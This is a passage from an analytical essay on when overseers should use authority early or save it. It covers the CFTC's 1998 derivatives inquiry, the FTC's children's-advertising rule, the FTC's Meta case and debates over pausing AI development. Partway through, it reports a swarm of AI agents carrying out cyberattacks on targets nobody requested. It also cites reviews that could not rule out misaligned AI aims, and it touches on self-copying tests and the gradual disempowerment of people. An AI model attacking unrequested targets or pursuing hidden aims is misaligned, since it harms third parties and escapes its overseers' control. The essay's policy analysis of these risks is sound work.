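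Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wanted to find out whether the over-the-counter derivatives market needed rules. In May 1998 the agency published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a "concept release" that asked for the public's views on matters such as disclosure, record-keeping and capital but did not propose any rules. Officials had already discussed derivatives at a tense meeting in April, and the dispute escalated soon afterwards, as POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* recounts from released documents.

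The treasury secretary and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) objected on the day the CFTC announced the release. In *Joint Statement by Treasury Secretary Robert E. Rubin*, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) expressed "grave concerns", questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction and warned that the release might add to legal uncertainty about some contracts.

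The objection that a list of questions could do harm had some legal basis. Futures generally had to trade on an exchange, and a court could refuse to enforce one that didn't. The CFTC had exempted many swaps from this rule in 1993 without settling whether they were futures. If it now appeared to be treating them as futures, a party losing money on a swap might try to get out of it. The SEC told Congress that ordinary swaps were not futures, and accused the CFTC of using its power to grant exemptions as cover for a broad regulatory agenda. Greenspan also argued that professionals dealing privately with one another did not need this kind of regulation.

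The Treasury proposed a law to restrain the CFTC, although Congress could have confirmed that existing contracts were valid and still let the agency study the market. In July, Born told a Senate committee that the proposal would stop the CFTC from acting in this market even in an emergency (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998). At the same hearing, Lawrence Summers, then deputy treasury secretary, defended the proposal and said that the release had worried everyone with an interest in the market.

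Within two months, in September, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It had derivatives contracts on more than $1 trillion of underlying assets, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a $3.6 billion rescue by private banks. In October, Congress froze the CFTC's power to make new rules for over-the-counter derivatives until the following spring.

The near-collapse did not gain the agency much support. At a later U.S. Senate hearing, a committee chairman said that he and a House colleague had asked for a study of derivatives in late 1998 because of the hedge fund's troubles, but also out of fear that the CFTC "might seek to unilaterally regulate these instruments". Born left in 1999. That November, a working group of officials that included her successor unanimously recommended excluding most of these contracts from the CFTC's control, and Congress did so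 in December 2000.

### Did 2008 prove Born right?

In September 2008 the insurer AIG nearly failed because it had sold huge amounts of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, without setting aside enough to cover them. The government began its rescue with an $85 billion loan. Other firms had trouble working out who owed what to whom, which made the panic worse. In 2011 the official inquiry concluded that over-the-counter derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis, and called the 2000 law a key turning point. The inquiry's four Republican members dissented and put more weight on other causes.

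The crisis is strong evidence that the CFTC had asked a good question. Officials told the public in 1998 that the market's professionals could look after themselves, but AIG's professionals could not. Greenspan acknowledged in October 2008 that credit default swaps had serious problems, but he maintained that most other derivatives had worked well.

The CFTC case is weaker evidence that the agency would have prevented the crisis if Congress had left it alone. The market for credit default swaps was tiny in 1998, and the agency had not drafted any rules. Even with full powers, it might have written weak rules or missed the swaps business that AIG ran largely from London. Bad mortgage lending would have caused large losses anyway.

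It is also unclear whether the CFTC lost its power because it asked the question. For years, banks had wanted Congress to settle the legal status of swaps, and the agency's governing statute was due for renewal in 2000. The agency might have lost the same power on the same date even if it had stayed quiet. If so, Born gave up little by speaking, since the administration would have opposed any attempt to use the power before then.

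A more patient chair might have waited for a crisis like that of September 1998, then asked the same questions with a frightening example to point to. But Born could not have known that one was coming, and Congress froze the agency's power even though it knew about the hedge fund.

### The FTC takes on children's television

Twenty years earlier, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had gone much further than asking a question. After petitions from consumer groups, it proposed rules in 1978 to restrict television advertising to children. The options included banning all advertising on programmes aimed at children under eight, and banning advertisements for the sugary foods most likely to cause tooth decay on programmes aimed at children under twelve. In *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, Westen (2006) recalls running the proceeding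 and says people later called it the most radical step any agency had ever conceived.

The FTC chose a weak legal basis. Foote and Mnookin (1980), in *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade*, note that it relied mainly on its power over "unfair" advertising, a standard with few precedents, although it had a well-established power over deceptive advertising. The unfairness standard would have supported a broader ban because the agency would not have had to show that a particular advertisement was misleading. But the standard also left fewer limits on what the agency might ban next, which helped to unite other industries against the FTC.

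The FTC lost support even among people who shared its aim. Michael Pertschuk, its chairman at the time, opened a later lecture, *Stoning the National Nanny* (Pertschuk, 1981), with a newspaper editorial from the start of the dispute. The newspaper agreed that children should eat less sugar but said the plan would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny".

Congress had to renew the FTC's funding authority every few years, a requirement that Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, calls the agency's Achilles' heel. Renewal had been stuck since 1977, before the FTC proposed the advertising rules, because many members wanted a veto over its regulations. After the proposal, food companies and broadcasters joined businesses already fighting the FTC over other matters. The delay left the agency without money for a day in the spring of 1980, and it had to close.

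President Carter signed the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* on 28 May. The act stopped the FTC from basing its children's advertising rule on unfairness and gave Congress a veto over the agency's future rules. It also limited the FTC's powers over funeral homes, insurance and several other subjects. The agency dropped the advertising rule in 1981.

The damage was serious but limited. Kintner, Smith and Goldston note in *The Effect of the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* that the FTC kept its basic enforcement powers, so it could still bring cases against individual companies. GAO (1982), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the FTC had little experience with the new veto by July 1982, having submitted two final rules. Congress had vetoed one, which would have made dealers disclose known defects in used cars. The Supreme Court struck down vetoes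 of this kind in 1983.

It is hard to say how much of this the advertising proposal caused, because the FTC had taken on many industries at once and the argument over its funding was already under way. But the proposal gave the FTC's opponents an example that voters could easily understand, and Congress wrote a specific ban on it into the law.

### Facebook's purchases and a remedy that lost its value

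Facebook, now Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC reviewed both purchases and allowed them. In December 2020 it sued to undo them, arguing that the company had kept a monopoly by buying its likely rivals. On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta.

The FTC kept its formal authority throughout, but a break-up became harder to carry out and less likely to achieve much. Suppose blocking the Instagram purchase in 2012 would have caused a loss of 10, and would have prevented a loss of 100 if Facebook was removing a future rival. The break-even belief would then have been 0.10. By 2025 Instagram had been part of the company for thirteen years. If splitting it off would by then have caused a loss of 40 and prevented only 50 of further harm, the break-even belief would have risen to 0.80. These figures are invented, but it is plausible that acting later would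 cause a larger loss and prevent less harm.

But the FTC could not legally have acted in 2012 on a belief of 0.10, because it would have had to persuade a court that the purchase was likely to harm competition. Instagram then had 13 employees and no revenue. The case fits Collingridge's dilemma, since the remedy would have been easiest to apply when there was the least evidence to justify it.

Elapsed time mattered to the ruling because the FTC had sued under a provision that covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the agency therefore had to prove that Meta was a monopoly at the time of the trial, rather than in 2012 or 2020.

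The market had also changed. The FTC wanted to compare Meta only with other apps for keeping up with friends, mainly Snapchat. But by 2025 Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They mostly watched videos, much as they would on TikTok, which had arrived in the United States in 2018. If the market included TikTok and YouTube, Meta had about 30% of users' time. With TikTok but not YouTube, its share was 54%, down from 58% in 2022, and Boasberg noted that the Supreme Court has never found monopoly power with a share below 75%. His 2021 and 2022 opinions on whether to dismiss the case had not mentioned TikTok.

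Meta helped bring about this change by rebuilding both apps around short videos. It had good commercial reasons, since it was losing users' time to TikTok. Still, the company under investigation was changing the market while the court was deciding how to define that market.

The FTC might have lost even if the trial had come sooner. Boasberg had doubted the agency's market definition since 2021 and warned it repeatedly that the case would be hard to prove. Waiting may even have produced useful evidence, because TikTok's growth showed that Meta's dominance was less secure than the FTC had feared. But that doesn't settle whether users would have been better off with an independent Instagram, which the court did not have to decide.

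A group of states led by New York filed its own suit over the purchases in December 2020. Boasberg dismissed it in 2021, largely because the states had waited too long, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

The FTC filed notice of its appeal on 20 January 2026. In its opening brief, quoted in MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026), the FTC argues that no other court has required it to prove a violation as of the date of the decision. Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia support the FTC in a brief from the Texas Office of the Attorney General (2026). They want courts to decide whether a company broke the law based on the facts when the agency sued, and to use current facts only to choose a remedy. They say defendants otherwise gain by dragging cases out.

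The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, replies in a brief supporting Meta that no merger would ever be final under the FTC's reading. It says a company could spend ten years combining two businesses and then have to separate them because of market conditions that no longer exist. The Chamber also notes that the FTC asked Congress in 2021 to add the words "has violated" to the provision, and Congress did not do so.

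The states and the Chamber are mostly worried about different delays. The states' rule would protect an agency's case during the five years between filing and judgment, but it would not make the agency file sooner, and the FTC sued eight years after the Instagram purchase. The Chamber points out that another part of the same law lets the FTC challenge past conduct through its own administrative proceedings. Some of what the agency lost may therefore be due to the route it chose. The appeal was still pending when MediaPost published *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) on 6 October.

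### What separates the cases

Support in the legislature greatly affected how much each agency lost. The FTC had many enemies in 1980, but it kept its main powers after Carter threatened to veto a bill that crippled it. Born faced opposition from both Congress and her own administration, so she had no ally with a veto. Five senators sided with Lincoln, and none with the San Francisco examiners. Gonzalez took up the examiners' cause, but most of the harm had occurred by the time his committee held its hearings.

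Such allies are easier to find when people can see the harm. Lincoln's losses were hidden in its accounts while its depositors were safe, and few voters had heard of swaps in 1998. Regulators can regain lost authority, but in both of these cases it took a disaster. After the thrift crisis, Congress gave bank regulators stronger powers and more money. In 2010, after the financial crisis, it gave the CFTC authority over most of the swaps it had barred the agency from regulating ten years earlier.

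An agency that acts early can sometimes gain power if the harm it guarded against becomes visible elsewhere. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide despite pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, and in 1962 Congress strengthened the agency's powers. Kelsey was in a better position than Born or Pertschuk because the company could not sell the drug without approval, and delay worked in the agency's favour.

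Asking a question protected the CFTC much less than one might expect. It proposed nothing, yet it lost most of its authority over the market it had asked about, whereas the FTC lost part of its rule-making power after proposing a sweeping ban. Differences in political support probably explain much of the gap. But the CFTC's question also threatened the validity of existing contracts, so banks had reason to fight it before any rule appeared. An agency that wants to investigate without provoking such a fight could first ask the legislature to guarantee existing contracts, which would weaken its opponents' case for removing its powers.

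## Should people halt AI development now or save the chance for later?

Governments can still stop the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, but some researchers expect this to get harder. The overseers here are governments and their voters, and the overseen are AI companies and, increasingly, the systems themselves. The most debated intervention is a pause, a temporary stop to the development of more capable models. A pause can end at any time, but a company or country that loses its lead during one may not get it back.

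### Is human authority over AI eroding?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that people's authority is slipping. It argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over most of this work, people lose that leverage, even if they keep their votes and no AI system rebels. The losses could also feed on each other, for example if companies that need few workers use their wealth to shape the law.

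Politics may also be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. He points out that in four years, models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives, and nobody has measured how fast human authority is eroding, if it is. Their argument would be weaker if governments that don't depend on their citizens' work or taxes usually kept serving those citizens. Oil states are a rough test of this, and the results are mixed. Norway is a democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and many other oil states are not. The argument would also be weaker if governments imposed stricter limits on AI companies as the companies grew richer. AI could even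 strengthen overseers. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the researcher Carl Shulman said AI advisers trusted by both officials and voters could have led to much better decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The case for saving a pause

In the same interview, Shulman explained why he had not signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, although he agreed with a later statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction. He thinks a pause is most valuable when AI is improving fastest. He expects progress to speed up enormously once AI systems can automate AI research, and having six months instead of two to work on a safety problem could then make a huge difference. The danger would also be easier to see by then, so more people would support a pause.

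Shulman also worries that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, would use up the chance of a later one. If only the most worried companies or countries stop, the least worried ones gain on them, and the careful developers have less of a lead to use when it matters. He would rather put political effort into measures that do more for safety and annoy fewer people, such as alignment research and giving governments the power to supervise AI companies. He said he might see a binding agreement among all the great powers differently.

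Since 2024, part of this argument has become a reason to act sooner. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A doubling is still well short of the speeds Shulman had in mind, so someone who accepts his argument could reasonably keep waiting.

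### The case for pausing now

People who want a pause as soon as possible doubt that anyone could stop at the last safe moment. Countries usually need years to negotiate a treaty, and development would continue in the meantime. By the time everyone agreed that the latest models were dangerous, it would be very late to start negotiating.

They also think pausing once would make it easier to pause again. Many people don't support a pause because they assume it is impossible, and a first pause would show them that it isn't. It would also leave inspectors, rules and agreements in place for the next one.

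Some people who favor halting now argue that a pause would be harder to achieve once AI reached human level. Companies would be making far more money from AI and would lobby harder to continue. AI that could speed up safety research could also speed up work on more capable models, probably by more, because progress there is easier to measure. A small group using such AI might do research that once took a large team, and inspectors would have much more trouble finding the group. But AI at that level might also take many people's jobs, and their anger could create more support for a pause than there is now.

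The claim about practice is the least certain of these. If the main obstacle is that few people expect AI to become dangerous soon, a first pause would remove only a minor obstacle, and the main one is already weakening by itself. Governments could also set up most of the machinery for a pause without pausing. Choosing a start date in advance might lead companies to rush to finish as much as possible before it. A company could reduce that risk by offering to stop on a certain date if its main rival did the same.

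### Does using authority deplete it or build it?

Much of this dispute is about how a first pause affects the chance of a second. Suppose there are two periods. A pause now would prevent a net loss of 10, and a pause later, when AI is improving faster, would prevent one of 60. If people don't pause now, there is a 0.5 chance that they will be able to pause later, so saving the pause would prevent an expected net loss of 0.5 × 60, or 30.

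Pausing AI development now might lower the chance of a later pause to 0.2 if authority weakens with use, or raise it to 0.7 if authority grows with use.

| Effect of pausing now | Chance of a later pause | Value of pausing now | Value of saving the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletes authority | 0.2 | 10 + 12 = 22 | 30 |
| No effect | 0.5 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 30 |
| Builds authority | 0.7 | 10 + 42 = 52 | 30 |

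In general, pausing now is better when

v₁ > (q − q′) × v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the values of the early and late pauses, q is the chance of a later pause if people wait, and q′ is that chance if they pause now. With these numbers, people should pause now unless doing so would cut the chance of a later pause by more than 17 percentage points. But Shulman thinks an early pause would probably be harmful in itself. If v₁ is −5, an early pause makes sense only if it raises the chance of a later one by more than 8 points.

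Eroding authority weakens the case for saving a pause for later. If the chance of a later pause will be 0.1 whatever people do, saving the pause is worth only 6, and pausing now is better even if it uses up all remaining authority. Someone who finds *Gradual Disempowerment* convincing can therefore agree with Shulman that willingness to pause is limited and still want to pause now. But erosion can't justify an early pause that does more harm than good and doesn't make a later one more likely.

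Each account may be right about a different kind of overseer. A company that pauses alone uses up its limited lead over its rivals, while a government that trains inspectors and passes a law still has both after the pause ends. Shulman's argument is therefore strongest against voluntary pauses, and his opponents' argument is strongest for pauses that governments enforce.

The effect may also depend on how people judge the first pause. The chance of a second might rise to 0.7 if they think the first was useful and fall to 0.2 if they think it was needless. With the other numbers unchanged, pausing now is better if there is at least a 27% chance that people will think it was useful. But a pause that works may look needless, as other successful interventions can.

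Researchers could tell the two accounts apart by looking at what happens when an overseer intervenes a second time. If use builds authority, the second intervention should be quicker and meet less resistance. If use depletes it, legislators should restrict the power after its first use, or companies that stopped once should refuse to stop again. The comparison would have to allow for growing public worry about AI, which could make a second pause easier even if the first had no effect. The CFTC in 1998 and the FTC in 1978–80 both lost powers, which fits depletion, but they had only asked questions or proposed rules and had no results to show.

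The United States first used such a power on 12 June 2026, when the government barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for every customer. The government lifted the ban on 30 June.

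For those 18 days, the government had real authority over two finished models. The episode gives much less evidence about whether the government could stop a company from training new ones. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that no American statute explicitly mentions training runs or limits on computing power, so the government would have to rely on emergency laws that courts may read narrowly. A single use of authority also doesn't show whether the next will be easier.

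### What did Anthropic's delay achieve?

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies admit independent evaluators and that democratic countries coordinate to limit the pace of AI, then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He was also responding to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

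In November, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he proposed legislation to slow development and announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

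The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated how much a six-week delay to Anthropic's training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic continues other research during the six weeks and can use better methods when the run starts.

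Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days at first. The table gives Lifland's median estimates, assuming companies follow the rule throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
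|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

A short wait can have a larger effect than a longer one-off delay because it recurs with each new model. These forecasts are highly uncertain, and the figures for 60 to 90 days generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They also measure only time, and the delay could matter far more than three days of slower progress if Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a serious security weakness.

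In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises the more basic objection that the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. Amodei compares outside evaluators to the supervisors inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without such backing may know a great deal but have no real authority. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

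Investors did not treat the new measures as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Restraint may cost companies less than they fear, or investors may not have expected the measures to restrain Anthropic much.

Lifland also values the 14-day wait as practice, a view that treats authority as a capacity. A good test will come when a rival releases a stronger model and Anthropic has to decide whether to keep waiting.

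Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei seems to think that the right choices at home could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States can't pause alone for years if it insists on staying ahead. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that his colleagues published a plan in July to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, until 2040.

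### Can test results decide when to stop?

Others would tie a pause to test results. Developers would have to stop once a model reached a set level of dangerous ability, for example by completing most of a series of tasks involved in copying itself to other computers, and could continue only after showing that they had dealt with the risk. Compared with an immediate halt, this would give researchers more capable models to study during the pause. It should also attract more support, because companies wouldn't have to give up anything they are already doing and few people would defend building a clearly dangerous system.

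The rule works only if the tests give a warning in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. A threshold that triggers a pause has to leave room for the progress developers can make while evaluators are still arguing about the previous models.

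A test for dangerous ability may also be easier to design than a test for dangerous intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They found the company's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

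The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. But the finding is a problem for any plan to wait for a clear alarm. If low ability is the main reason for thinking the models safe, that reason weakens with each new generation. As in the earlier examples, worsening evidence lowers the bar for acting, and a rule that waits for proof of misalignment ignores this. A safer rule would require developers to show that a more capable model is safe before they continue. That rule would stop development more often, sometimes when the model was harmless.

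Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, fears that early rules would lock in bad arrangements. A licensing system written for today's companies might protect them from competitors or give a government too much control over AI, and it could long outlast the danger that justified it. This makes starting a pause look less reversible and strengthens the case for waiting. A fixed end date would help, but companies could then wait for that date. Ball's worry applies to test-based rules too, since someone has to write the tests and decide who passes.

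### How long is a delay worth its cost?

Delay also has a cost if advanced AI would save lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and asks when the people alive today should want the operation. The philosopher's basic model makes these assumptions:

- Only people who are already alive count.
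- Without superintelligence, they will live another 40 years on average.
- If superintelligence goes well, it will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.
- If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.
- Safety research reduces the risk for as long as people wait.

If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 years is more than 40 years, where x is the risk that everyone dies. That is true for any risk below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the threshold would fall to 33%.

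Choosing a date gives less extreme answers. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. With Bostrom's figures, and a risk that falls by a constant percentage each year, people should launch once the risk has dropped to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and k is the rate at which safety research reduces the remaining risk. (If the risk falls by 10% over a year, k is 0.105.)

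| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Bostrom likewise finds that launching superintelligence early is favoured when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. The longest delays occur when progress is between these extremes, and they usually last less than ten years. Delays are longer if people care less about the distant future and shorter if they expect life to be much better after superintelligence.

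The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumption that only existing people count. Bostrom notes that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be right as long as they make extinction less likely. Anyone who uses the figure to guide policy is therefore also accepting that the loss of every future generation adds nothing to the harm.

For many versions of the model, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to the necessary capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which is close to Shulman's advice. But the basic model assumes that people can choose the launch date freely and will not lose control over it. Pausing would require someone to hold back a nearly finished system of immense commercial and military value, just when supporters of an early pause expect restraint to be hardest. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

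### Keeping a halt possible

People who disagree about when to pause AI development could still agree to preserve the ability to pause it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks a long international halt will be necessary, but they argue that even people who doubt this should want to be able to stop.

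In the two-period example, an off switch that raised the chance of a later pause from 0.5 to 0.7, without any pause now, would be worth 0.2 × 60, or 12. That is slightly more than the early pause would achieve, and the switch wouldn't use up any company's lead. It could still use up political support if opponents saw it as the first step towards a halt. Ball's concern also applies, because whoever controls the switch would have great power over the industry.

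Computer chips are the most promising place to start. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for producing them. Governments could therefore track new chips much more easily than ideas, but they would also have to find the many chips already in use.

One proposal borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Governments would cap AI low enough that a cheat would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The cap has to be lower than it first appears, because better models speed up the work on their successors. Suppose a cheat would need a year to get from 60% to 80% of the way to a dangerous system, but only six months to cover the remaining 20%. If inspectors need nine months to discover and stop the project,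 a cap at 80% is too high, even if models at that level are harmless.

This kind of authority would erode too. As researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, a fixed limit on chips would do less to restrain AI development. Governments would have to tighten the limit over time or also restrict that research, which would be far harder to police.

### Could the race lead to a preventive attack?

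States that can't agree on a halt may try to impose one on each other. In a scenario that Barnett and Scher call "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep AI development slow by threatening to interfere with any rival that gets too far ahead. For this to work, AI projects must be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but open enough for rival states to see their progress and disrupt it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

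*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what might happen if other governments came to believe that AI was about to give the United States overwhelming power. Those governments might attack first, even if the belief was wrong. This danger is a version of the commitment problem. The United States could promise never to use AI to threaten another country's survival, but a rival would have good reason to doubt it. Once the United States was much stronger, it could gain enormously by breaking the promise, and a later government, or the same one with far more power, might want different things.

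Reputational damage might not deter the United States, and American voters might not punish a leader who broke a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to attack another country's sovereignty in this way, though many of these steps depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack, because a rival would be unsure about more than American intentions. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can bring overwhelming power, a 50% chance that the United States would get that power first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. Multiplying these gives an overall danger of 12.5%. If the rival would attack only when it put the danger above 10%, lowering the last estimate to 30% would keep it from attacking,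 since the danger would fall to 7.5%.

In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep an accident from looking like an attack, but it would do little to reassure a rival about what the United States would do with overwhelming power. A verified limit on AI capabilities would be more reassuring, because the rival would not have to trust American intentions. But it would require both countries to accept much the same inspections as a halt would.

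## Can an overseer avoid the choice?

So far, the overseer has had to choose between a drastic step and waiting. It may also be able to gain time with a reversible step, commit in advance to acting if certain evidence appears, make its policy hard to repeal, or set a date for deciding again.

### Buying time

In the worked example, suppose the overseer's belief is 0.50, an 80% accurate signal is coming, and the overseer's authority has an even chance of surviving until then. The average loss is 50 if the overseer never acts, and 40 if it either acts now or waits. If it could secure its authority until the signal arrives, waiting would lose 30. Suppose securing its authority adds 5 to that loss. The total would be 35, which is 15 better than never acting. Securing authority would remain the best option as long as it added less than 10 to the loss.

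The table shows how the highest price worth paying depends on the overseer's belief, if its authority otherwise has an even chance of surviving.

| Probability that the threat is real | Best choice without a holding step | Loss from that choice | Loss from waiting with secure authority | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Wait | 25.6 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.40 | Wait | 32.8 | 25.6 | 7.2 |
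| 0.50 | Either | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.60 | Act | 40 | 34.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.70 | Act | 40 | 38.8 | 1.2 |

A holding step is most useful when the overseer is torn between acting and waiting. An overseer that is nearly sure of the threat should skip the holding step and act.

Merger law relies heavily on such steps. Companies planning a large merger in the United States generally must notify the government and wait 30 days, and the FTC can ask a court for an injunction to keep the companies separate while it challenges the deal. The FTC could have sought an injunction against Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012. Once the two businesses had combined, a temporary order could no longer make them easy to separate.

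The step also has to stop the kind of erosion the overseer faces. Suspending a chief executive may keep them from replacing the directors, but it won't stop the staff from leaving for a competitor.

Renewing a freeze is usually worth less than imposing it the first time. After an alarm, the overseer in the example should act. After an all-clear, its belief is only 0.20, so a second freeze would be worth at most 1.6, even if another 80% signal were coming and authority again had an even chance of surviving. An overseer that keeps renewing the freeze loses 5 each time, more than the freeze is worth, to delay a decision it already has enough evidence to make.

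### When a temporary step starts the fight

In 2018, the CBS directors asked for a court order as a holding step, and the request alerted Shari Redstone in time for her to change the bylaws.

Suppose an attempted freeze costs 5 and succeeds with probability f, and that a failed attempt costs the overseer its authority. With a belief of 0.50, the expected loss is

5 + 30f + 50(1 − f)

This is below 40 only if f is above 0.75. If the overseer could still take the drastic step after a failed attempt, the 50 would become 40, and the freeze would be worth trying whenever f was above 0.50. An overseer should therefore have the drastic step ready before it asks for a temporary one. The CBS directors could not fall back on their main plan, because the new bylaws blocked that too.

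The overseen party's reaction depends on how much the freeze harms it and what it expects to happen afterwards. Suppose the party would lose 5 from a freeze and 50 from a later intervention, but can escape both by fighting back, which would lose it 20. If the overseer's signal is right 80% of the time, an innocent party expects to lose 5 + 0.2 × 50, or 15, by accepting the freeze, so it accepts. A guilty party expects to lose 45, so it fights. But if the freeze itself does 15 in harm, even an innocent party expects to lose 25 and will fight. A freeze of a few months can do that much damage to a young company racing its rivals.

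A freeze is therefore least likely to provoke a fight if it does little harm to an innocent party and takes effect before anyone can respond. American courts can sometimes issue a short restraining order before notifying the other side and hold the hearing afterwards. A party that expects something worse may even welcome a freeze, as some rising states have limited their own arms to avoid an attack.

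### A trigger for closing banks

An overseer that expects to hesitate can commit itself in advance. In 1991 Congress made such a commitment for bank regulators, who had let many failing thrifts stay open. GAO's *Bank Supervision* testimony that March reported that regulators should have taken stronger action in 37 of the 72 cases it examined. It proposed a "tripwire system" in which specific problems would force regulators to act.

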